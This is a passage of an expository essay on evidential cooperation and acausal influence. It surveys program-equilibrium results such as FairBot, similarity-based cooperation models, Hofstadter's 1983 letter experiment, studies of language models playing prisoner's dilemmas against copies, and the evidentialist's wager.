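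Treutlein thinks it plausible that similar agents would adopt a simple solution like this if humans did, but lists a rigorous justification for that inference as an open problem. Some players may also prefer a deal with fewer players. In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperating. The first two can get 8 each by working together, which leaves the third with only 5, so no deal that protects the third player can satisfy the other two.

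The model can represent doubts about similarity by dividing each type into players who decide as you do and players whose choices are independent of yours. As in the million-agent model, cooperation can be worthwhile even if the first group is a tiny share of a very large population, provided that it isn't much rarer among players with other values. In the two-type example, if everyone of your type decides as you do, cooperation is worthwhile only if more than half of the other type also decide as you do.

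Treutlein's model assumes that EDT agents' choices depend on each other in a certain way and shows what the agents should do as a result. Treutlein explicitly sets aside where that dependence comes from and how anyone could detect it. Spohn traces it to earlier causal contact between the players, but distant civilisations have had none. Treutlein suggests that the dependence could instead come from similar algorithms in similar situations.

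More recent mathematical work allows for dependence between some players but not others. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) treats Nash and dependency equilibria as opposite extremes, and studies the cases in between using a graph of which players' choices depend on one another. Such a graph could represent Chi and Aldred's suggestion that agents fall into clusters, with influence only inside each cluster, although the modeller would still have to specify which players are connected.

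### Programs that read each other's code

In other models, the agents can learn about each other. In one, two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither person would gain by submitting a different program.

The oldest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and anyone who submits a different program against it gets a payoff of at most 1 instead of 3. Because the match must be exact, cooperation is even more fragile under this rule than on the fragile view. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program's code would make the other defect, even though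 the comment doesn't change what the program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that examine what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. The simplest example, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

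When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They nevertheless cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose S had a proof. There would then be a proof that each program cooperates.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning by examining the code, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true.
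4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system of this kind can prove that about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. S therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

The last step is surprising because it looks circular. By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to be identical. Barasz and colleagues show that it works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different proof systems. The programs only need to share the rule "cooperate if you can prove the other will cooperate" and enough logic to recognise that rule in each other.

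This makes cooperation robust to differences in wording, but not to every difference in how programs decide. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compare a FairBot that can search only proofs up to a certain length with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. They prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps what the programs do. Two FairBots with a long enough search cooperate, so their mirror images defect, because each finds a proof that the other will. This happens even though the mirror image's rule looks more generous than FairBot's.

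A FairBot and its mirror image use the same kind of search with the same limit, yet when they meet, the FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. So agents can share nearly all of their reasoning and still choose differently, although Oesterheld's reasons for expecting few negatively correlated agents still apply to evolved reasoners.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. So two different programs can cooperate even though neither cooperates with everyone.

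The original proofs set no limit on how long a program can search for a proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which covers two FairBots playing each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) listed a limited version of PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified their results about limited searches in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

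Programs can also cooperate without proofs, by simulating each other. If each program only simulated the other, neither would finish. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies that action. When two such programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every simulation above it copies that choice.

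If the small probability is 0.01, a program that always defects gets an average of 1.03 against Oesterheld's 2019 program, while one that always cooperates gets 3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this kind respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same. Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players, but they show that simulation can support a much wider range of outcomes if all the programs share a source of random numbers.

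### Programs that know only how similar they are

It is a strong assumption that a program can read its opponent's entire code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give each program only one number, which measures how different the two programs are and may contain random error.

In the paper's main example, each person chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. The payoffs can be the same as before (3, 1, 4 and 0). If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. The table shows what happens if only the first person chooses a lower threshold.

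| First person's threshold | First program cooperates | Second program cooperates | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Lowering the threshold makes the first program defect more often, but it also makes the two programs less similar, so the second program defects more often too. When the first program's cooperation falls by two percentage points, the second's falls by one. This amounts to an influence of 0.5, which is above the 1/3 needed in this game, so neither person gains by lowering their threshold. Cooperation declines gradually as the programs become less similar.

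However, in every equilibrium where the programs ever cooperate, their thresholds are the same. The example therefore shows that identical programs can cooperate when they are unsure how similar they are, but it doesn't show that different programs will settle on cooperating. The distribution of the errors also matters. If the errors are normally distributed and the payoff for mutual cooperation is only 2, each program cooperates at most half the time in equilibrium.

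The measure of similarity largely determines the result. With a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. This includes very unequal outcomes, even if the measure has only two values, "similar" and "different". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that if the measure treats both players alike and meets two further conditions, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game like the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff. Choosing a measure is a problem similar to choosing how to describe an act, since a different measure can lead to a different agreement.

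They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in a more complex version of the game, where full cooperation gave each network −1 and full defection −5. Networks that started at random and took turns adapting to each other ended up at or close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, the networks went on to reach a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs, with an average payoff of about −2.77 over all 28. Since the researchers had trained the networks in each pair separately, this is better evidence than the threshold example that agents can cooperate without being identical, although the networks had to learn to cooperate with copies first.

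A newer model, from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), treats similarity as a matter of degree without measuring it. Each pair of players has a similarity value b between 0 and 1. A player considering a switch to another strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the old strategy. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if no player wants to switch under this assumption. This is a Nash equilibrium when b is 0. When b is 1, the players choose whichever strategy is best if everyone uses it.

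Here b is another name for influence. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, switching from mutual defection to cooperation yields 3b instead of 1, so players switch if b is above the familiar threshold of 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues use, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b is above 1/2.

The general guarantee is weaker in large groups. An equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs, where n is the number of players. If b is 0.95, this limit is 5% for two players but about 62% for 20. That is the worst case, and the outcome is much better in some games. In the game about contributing to a common fund, a similarity above 1/2 is still enough for everyone to cooperate. For intermediate values of b, some games have no equilibrium.

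Kundu and colleagues intend the model mainly to describe how language models behave, and acknowledge that it assumes EDT-like reasoning. Like Treutlein, they treat the strength of the link as an input.

### When agents can't observe each other

Distant agents can't read each other's code, run each other or receive a similarity score. Duclaux and colleagues study program games without such information, where each person could always make their program choose any action without changing what the other program observes. They prove that the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are then the Nash equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. Agents who observe nothing about each other are the extreme case, since every change one of them makes goes unnoticed.

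One way around this might be to reason about which opponents probably exist. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that is given probabilities for what its opponent might be. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. A person could form similar beliefs about aliens from evolution or from general arguments about rationality. But neither side's beliefs would depend on what the other actually did, so someone who expects the other side to cooperate for this reason can defect and still expect it to cooperate.

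The theorem shows only that ECL can't work by the same mechanism as these programs. It doesn't refute ECL, because it assumes that one person can change their program while the other's stays the same. Supporters of ECL deny that you should reason this way when the other person thinks like you.

The program games also give little support to acausal influence in particular, because a CDT agent would accept their results. Your opponent's program reads or measures the one you submit, so your choice of program causes it to cooperate or defect. To avoid the dispute about Newcomb's problem, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analyse the game from the viewpoint of the people who submit the programs. Barasz and colleagues say that their results have no direct implications for humans, who can't read each other nearly so well.

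The program games refute one argument for the fragile view, that agents who differ at all can't cooperate even in principle. Two FairBots with different code can cooperate for reasons that each can verify. However, they do this by reading each other's code. To expect cooperation from a stranger you can't observe, you need some other reason to believe that its decision matches yours.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues try to model how an agent could form such a belief. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Each agent has a single set of beliefs about its own behaviour and everything else, so considering an action can change what it expects others to do, even if nobody has told it how similar they are. The resulting equilibria are closely related to Spohn's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the framework can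 reproduce every dependency equilibrium if the agents also share a correlating signal.

This is closer to the situation of distant reasoners than a game in which programs exchange code, because the link comes from the agent's own beliefs. An agent that has often met others like itself could learn how well its choices predict theirs. For aliens it will never observe, it would have to extrapolate from those encounters or rely on the probabilities it started with.

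## What people and language models do against similar opponents

Formal models mostly assume how strongly players' choices are linked. Experiments can show what people and language models do when they think an opponent resembles them. The results bear on three different questions:

- whether players' choices match
- whether players believe their choices will match
- whether one player's choice is still evidence about another's once you know what they have in common

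The dispute about how far acausal influence reaches depends on whether your own choice is evidence of what others will choose, but most experiments address whether agents choose alike or expect each other to. These questions can have different answers. British drivers nearly all keep left and expect each other to, but you learn nothing about other drivers by keeping left yourself, because you already know the law.

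### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends and told them they were all about equally bright. Each was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each of the other 19. Mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection paid $1 each. If only one of a pair defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. The letter told the players to get as much money for themselves as they could and not to consult anyone. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

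Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each defector received 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator received 5 × $3 = $15. Two players picked at random had only a 56% chance of having made the same choice. This counts against assuming that intelligent people with the same problem and the same incentives will choose alike.

Hofstadter's result doesn't refute his claim about ideal reasoners, because his friends may not have relied on reasoning alone. He later wished he had added a paragraph telling them to do so and pointing out that everyone else was reading the same instruction.

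The players' reasons varied too. David Policansky defected because it paid more whatever the others did. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over wanting to cooperate, but defected because he decided that his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Morgan and Brenner both cooperated, but nothing in their reasoning linked the two decisions.

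Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that defecting against that many cooperators would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He used his own inclinations as evidence about the others but treated their choices as fixed when he made his own.

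Hofstadter also treated the replies as evidence about one another. When the first seven were five defections and two cooperations, he wondered whether the final result would be about 14 to 6, as it turned out to be. He compared this to forecasting an election from a few early results. People feel much the same mixture of pressures, so a small sample indicates how many will cooperate and how many will defect, even though individuals differ.

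Suppose you initially consider every possible share of cooperators equally likely, and you treat your own choice as evidence about that share. If you cooperate, you should think another player has a 2/3 chance of cooperating, and if you defect, a 1/3 chance. Your influence is the difference, 1/3. This isn't enough to make cooperation the better choice in Hofstadter's game, where you would expect $2.00 per opponent from cooperating and $2.33 from defecting. If you had already seen the 20 replies, your own choice would add little evidence, and your influence on another player drawn from the same group would be only 1/23, or about 0.04.

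A player who accepted Hofstadter's argument would have gained by cooperating only if enough others accepted it too. If a block of players all choose alike and everyone else defects, each member earns more by cooperating only if the block contains at least 8 of the 20 players. If six players outside the block cooperate for reasons of their own, the block has to contain at least 10. Hofstadter writes that nearly everyone he wrote to missed the argument, so a superrational player would probably have earned more by defecting.

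Similarity can make cooperation harder. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised a game in which 20 former classmates sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain and Wolf would push. If each of the other 19 independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, pushing has the higher expected payoff. Someone who feels slightly tempted to push, and assumes that the others do as well, may therefore talk themselves into pushing. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and he thinks clever players are more vulnerable to it than slow ones.

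### Whether people expect others to choose as they do

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed that people cooperate in a one-shot dilemma when they think the other player is similar enough to them. Let p be the probability that the other player chooses as you do, whichever choice you make. Cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S and defecting is worth pP + (1 − p)T, so you should cooperate if

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

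With Hofstadter's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the probability p that the other player's choice matches yours is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A match is equally likely whether you cooperate or defect, so your influence is 2p − 1, which is about 0.43 at the threshold.

In Fischer's experiments, people cooperated more when they saw their opponent as more similar, which supported the model as a description of behaviour. This shows that beliefs about similarity affect choices, but not that those beliefs are correct. People may also think they influence their opponent's choice when the opponent is only likely to choose the same thing, as in the earlier example of Bob, who is 90% likely to cooperate whatever you do.

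The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found a similar effect in a 1984 study of voting. Participants imagined that they supported one of two equally large parties. Some read that the election would depend on how many of each party's supporters turned out, and others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. People in the first group were more willing to vote and more inclined to think that their party's chances depended on whether they themselves voted, although one vote among millions makes almost no difference in either case. They seem to have treated their own decision as a sign of what like-minded people would do.

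To believe this, participants had to think that their choice was stronger evidence of turnout among their own party's supporters than among the other party's. If it had been equally strong evidence for both, voting would not have been good news for their party. In effect, they assumed an influence ratio above 1. The experiment measured their expectations about an imaginary election, so it can't show whether the assumption was true.

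Psychologists use the term "social projection" for the general tendency to judge others by yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Orbell and Dawes on a prisoner's dilemma that players may decline to play. If either declines, both get nothing. Mutual defection costs both players money, so the game is worth playing only if you expect the other player to cooperate. If players expect others to resemble them, cooperators will play more often than defectors.

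An example with invented numbers shows why this helps cooperators. Suppose half the players are cooperators and the other half are defectors. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each −1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −2. If everyone has to play, cooperators average 0 and defectors average 1. If cooperators choose to play 80% of the time and defectors 20%, cooperators average 0.48 and defectors 0.22.

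In their 1993 experiments, Orbell and Dawes found that players earned more on average when they could decline to play. People who would have cooperated in the compulsory game earned more than they would have there, while people who would have defected generally earned less. Under some conditions, the cooperators earned more than the defectors. Players who expected cooperation seemed to infer it from their own tendency to cooperate, not from any ability to judge their opponents. That tendency was useful evidence, but a CDT agent could use it in the same way when deciding whether to play, and then defect.

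People also treat others this way because of irrelevant similarities. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

### What language models do when told they are similar

Researchers first studied language models' views on decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. In a more recent test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 trials. Models from different companies can agree closely about decision theory, though they may have learned this from overlapping texts. Their answers also don't show how they would act against each other.

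Kundu and colleagues tested this with nine models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reason about the same strategic problem. They also told it that each player was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other player had the same information. They ran each model ten times at each score.

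| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, reaching always at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of runs when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Cooperates in some runs at every score, with a slow rise |

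When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores therefore had a large effect on what most of the models chose.

The score at which a model should start cooperating depends on what "similar" means. The models usually took a score of 60% to mean that the opponent copies the model's choice 60% of the time and otherwise defects. The model's influence is then 0.6, and cooperating is the better choice at scores above 50%. In a few runs, they instead assumed that an opponent who didn't match their choice would do the opposite, as in Fischer's version, where cooperating is better only above 75%.

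Expecting the other player to make the same choice isn't enough for cooperation. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. A CDT agent would reason the same way against its twin.

The models that responded to the score also responded to the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit of the other player's cooperation, the threshold fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached between 10% and 30%. Cooperation was much rarer with more than one opponent. In a game about contributing to a common fund, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, and Claude stopped altogether.

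Wording affected some models more than others. When the prompt said how different the players were instead of how similar, Gemini barely changed, but Claude defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. The two descriptions carry the same information, so this sensitivity somewhat supports Jim Buhler's worry that small differences can change a decision.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Another language model classified the reasons and found that the models usually tried to maximise their own points. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the written reasoning, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, a problem that *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica,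 2025) also raises.

### Whether the models were right to cooperate

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the opponent will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether the models took this into account by telling them that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude treated the random scores much like any others.

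The researchers also calculated real scores for pairs of models in two ways, using 150 questions from each of four sets. One method usually measured how often the two models gave the same answers. The other showed a model its opponent's answers and explanations and asked it to judge how similar the two models were. The models then played the dilemma knowing only the resulting score. The table gives their average payoffs, where 1 means everyone defects and 2 means everyone cooperates.

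| Questions used for the score | Score based on matching answers | Score based on a model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality traits | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models didn't become more or less alike from one row to the next. With the expert-level questions, changing how the researchers obtained the score turned almost universal defection into cooperation most of the time. The scores seem to have produced much of the matching, because both players read a score and responded to it.

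General similarity was also a poor guide to whether a model would cooperate. Every pair of models scored between 62% and 99%, except when scores were based on matching answers to the expert-level questions. Some of these pairs included GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every score in the earlier test. A model that cooperated with it because of a high score would have got nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini would have got 3. Two models can give similar answers about personality and moral dilemmas but respond in opposite ways to the same argument for cooperating.

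*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers and generations, and also found that they differ on cooperation, though they behave similarly in competitive games. Similar play in competitive games would therefore be weak evidence that two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether one run is evidence about another

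None of this yet shows whether one model's choice is evidence about another's. Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5's true rate of cooperation at a similarity score of 80% is 70%. Two runs will then match 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But each run's random variation is independent, so if you already know the rate, seeing one run cooperate gives you no further evidence about the other, and the acausal influence is zero.

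A model that doesn't know its own cooperation rate could have some influence over another run. If it considers every rate equally likely, its influence is 1/3, as in the calculation for Hofstadter's letter. That is less than the 1/2 it needs in this game. But if it knows that its runs almost always agree and doesn't yet know whether they will cooperate or defect, its influence is close to 1. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma come closest to this case, because they switched sharply from defecting to cooperating as the score rose. This influence would largely disappear once the model saw the results of its earlier runs.

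These results leave the main question for ECL open. They show that near copies can be very consistent, which is necessary for strong influence between them. They don't show that influence survives when agents learn more about themselves, or that a model has influence over a distant agent that wasn't trained on similar text.

*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that infer how similar they are from past interactions instead of receiving a similarity score. This is more realistic, but if past interactions show how the other agent usually behaves, your own choice may give you no further evidence about what it will do.

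### Copies, strangers and named opponents

If shared reasoning is what matters, a model should cooperate as readily with a stranger that reasons the same way as with a copy of itself. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covers seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They varied both whether the opponent was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their apparent preference for copies was a response to the expected correlation.

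This fits the broad view's claim that identity isn't what matters. But the researchers told the models whether to expect the same conclusion, so the result shows how models act on a belief about correlation, not whether they would be right to hold that belief about a stranger. Za and colleagues also found that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, which counts against the view that a commitment to rationality makes agents choose alike.

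Simply telling a model that it faces itself has less predictable effects. Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player got back 0.8 points for each point contributed. Contributing nothing was therefore better against an opponent whose choice was fixed, but contributing everything was better against a perfect copy, since both players would get 16 points per round instead of 10.

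In some games, the researchers falsely told each model that it was playing against itself, and in others they mentioned only "another AI agent". They also told each model to put the collective first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it no goal. They ran 100 games for each combination. The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points per round, when the models were told they were playing themselves.

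| Model | Both told to put the collective first | Both told to maximise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Superrationality would predict the increase among the selfish players. The decrease among the collective players is harder to explain, since playing against a copy should give them no reason to contribute less.

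The effect also depended on the prompts. Long and Teplica repeated the study with reworded prompts, without reminding the models of the rules and the opponent's name in every round, and without asking for reasons. The changes in these two conditions ranged from −0.6 to +0.5 points, and selfish Llama and Qwen players contributed less when told they were playing themselves. Because the game was repeated, the models could also respond to each other's earlier contributions. The results are therefore weak evidence about acausal influence, but they show that a small change of wording can reverse how a model responds to being told about a copy.

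### How training can discourage cooperation with copies

Training can change how a model treats its copies even when the copies remain equally similar. In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some versions described price wars or mountaineering. In others, points depended on whether each copy's haiku mentioned a river. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 responses and scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15.

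This way of scoring rewards defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If 12 of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 0.47 points. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.60. Training therefore makes defection more likely, although every response would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. After 70 steps of training, Kimi had learned to defect.

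After training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. It called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 trials, up from 0 of 20 before training. On 130 attitude questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset, 24 answers moved from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and developers are unlikely to train ordinary models directly on twin dilemmas. But the experiment illustrates Chi's suggestion that evolution should favour CDT in the limit. Selecting agents by how well each does against the others can remove the disposition to cooperate with copies, even though every copy would benefit from keeping it.

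### Copies with different goals

None of these studies measures the influence ratio. To do that, researchers would have to give copies of one model different goals and test whether a copy's choice in a one-shot game is better evidence about copies with the same goal than about copies with a different goal. Long and Teplica gave some opponents different goals, but those opponents were also different models. In their games between real copies, they gave every copy the same goal to make the results easier to interpret.

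Like a survey of philosophers, a single version of the game would give only one pair of rates, so the test would need many versions. Suppose researchers tried four and found these rates of cooperation (the figures are invented):

| Version of the game | Copies that want paperclips | Copies that want staples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |

A copy that wants paperclips and doesn't know which version it is in would have an influence of 0.20 on other copies that want paperclips and 0.12 on copies that want staples. That influence ratio of about 1.7 would be low enough for cooperation in the million-agent model. A copy that knew both its version and the rates would have no influence on either group, so the researchers would also have to decide how much the copies should know.

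They would also need to check that the prompts actually gave the copies different goals. *More at Stake* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which five models played with either a selfish or a cooperative persona. When no payoff in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when given the selfish persona. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative one. Changing the size of the payoffs shouldn't change what a selfish player wants, so telling a model to have a goal may not be enough to make it pursue that goal consistently.

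## What to do when unsure how far influence reaches

Nobody has measured the influence ratio, so anyone who takes acausal influence seriously has to act without knowing whether it reaches agents with other values. Some think the size of the universe makes cooperation worthwhile despite this uncertainty. Others think you should act only on your own values until there is better evidence.

### Many small chances

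The simplest reason to cooperate despite weak influence is Oesterheld's argument from large numbers. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million.

Oesterheld distinguishes this from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has a positive expected value. The mugging relies on a single small chance, whereas ECL relies on a great many that are nearly independent. Oesterheld compares this to a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls, even though any one ball is unlikely to be blue.

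Chi and Aldred argue in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that ECL becomes a Pascal's mugging only if you probably influence nobody and have a small chance of influencing everybody. If you are certain that you influence each agent slightly, the effects add up. If you instead have a small chance of influencing each agent's decision, you almost certainly influence many agents, as long as the chances are somewhat independent.

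For example, suppose you have a 1% chance of being linked to each of a billion agents. If the chances are independent, the number of links will almost certainly be within 10,000 of 10 million. If all the links depend on a single fact, there is a 99% chance that you have none and a 1% chance that you have a billion. The expected number of links is the same in both cases, but someone who would refuse the mugger might act in the first case but not the second, especially if the chance were one in a billion instead of 1%.

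Chi and Aldred doubt that your chances of influencing different strangers all depend on one fact, unless you are very confident in CDT. But how far influence reaches could be such a fact. If influence requires two decisions to be outputs of exactly the same computation, you may have no influence over almost all strangers. Other versions of the fragile view leave the chances independent. In the earlier example with 50 judgments, a stranger had a 0.5% chance of matching you on all of them, so about 5 million out of a billion such strangers would match. This answers the Pascal's mugging objection, though the influence ratio could still be too high for cooperation.

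*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes a similar argument about voting, using the example of a voter in New Jersey, where polls give the better candidate well over a 99% chance of winning. Under CDT, one more vote matters only if the result is within a vote of a tie. Under EDT, the voter's choice is also evidence about what many similar people will do, and their votes together could change the result.

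An election has a threshold, so even thousands of extra votes may change nothing. ECL mostly avoids this problem, since the good that agents do in separate parts of the universe usually adds up. Oesterheld notes some exceptions. For example, if you want at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere and don't care about further copies, 10 million more cooperators may be no better for you than one.

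### The wager for evidential decision theory

The large-numbers argument assumes that acausal influence is a reason to act. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (by MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein and others) addresses people who doubt this. It argues that an altruist who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should typically follow EDT, even if CDT seems considerably more likely.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. Under CDT you should take both boxes, because that saves one more life whatever box B contains. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent expects to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both. So 8.8 lives are at stake if EDT is correct, and one life if CDT is. If you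 weight these stakes by how likely you think each theory is, you should take only box B when you give EDT more than about a 10% chance.

A large universe probably contains many similar agents who face similar choices, which raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT. Suppose that taking only box B raises by 0.01 the probability that each of 100,000 other agents does the same. You can then expect about 1,000 more of them to take only box B, which saves about 8,800 more lives. Only one life is still at stake under CDT, so a 0.012% chance that EDT is correct would be enough to favor taking only box B. The same reasoning applies to FDT, which also takes such agents into account.

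The wager assumes that you should hedge between decision theories instead of following the correct one. MacAskill and colleagues support this with several cases. In one, you know box A is empty, and box B contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only box B. A CDT agent is indifferent between taking only box B and taking both, while an EDT agent strongly prefers taking only box B, so even someone 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by leaving the empty box.

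In another case, before choosing between the boxes of medicine, you can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory. Neither theory recommends paying, since each already gives you an answer, but refusing seems reckless when lives are at stake. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

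Hedging this way requires a common scale for the stakes under the two theories, and MacAskill and colleagues propose one. They also limit the wager to cases where you don't consider one theory vastly more likely than the other. Chi and Aldred accept that the wager would be a kind of Pascal's mugging for someone almost certain of CDT, but they don't think anyone should be that certain.

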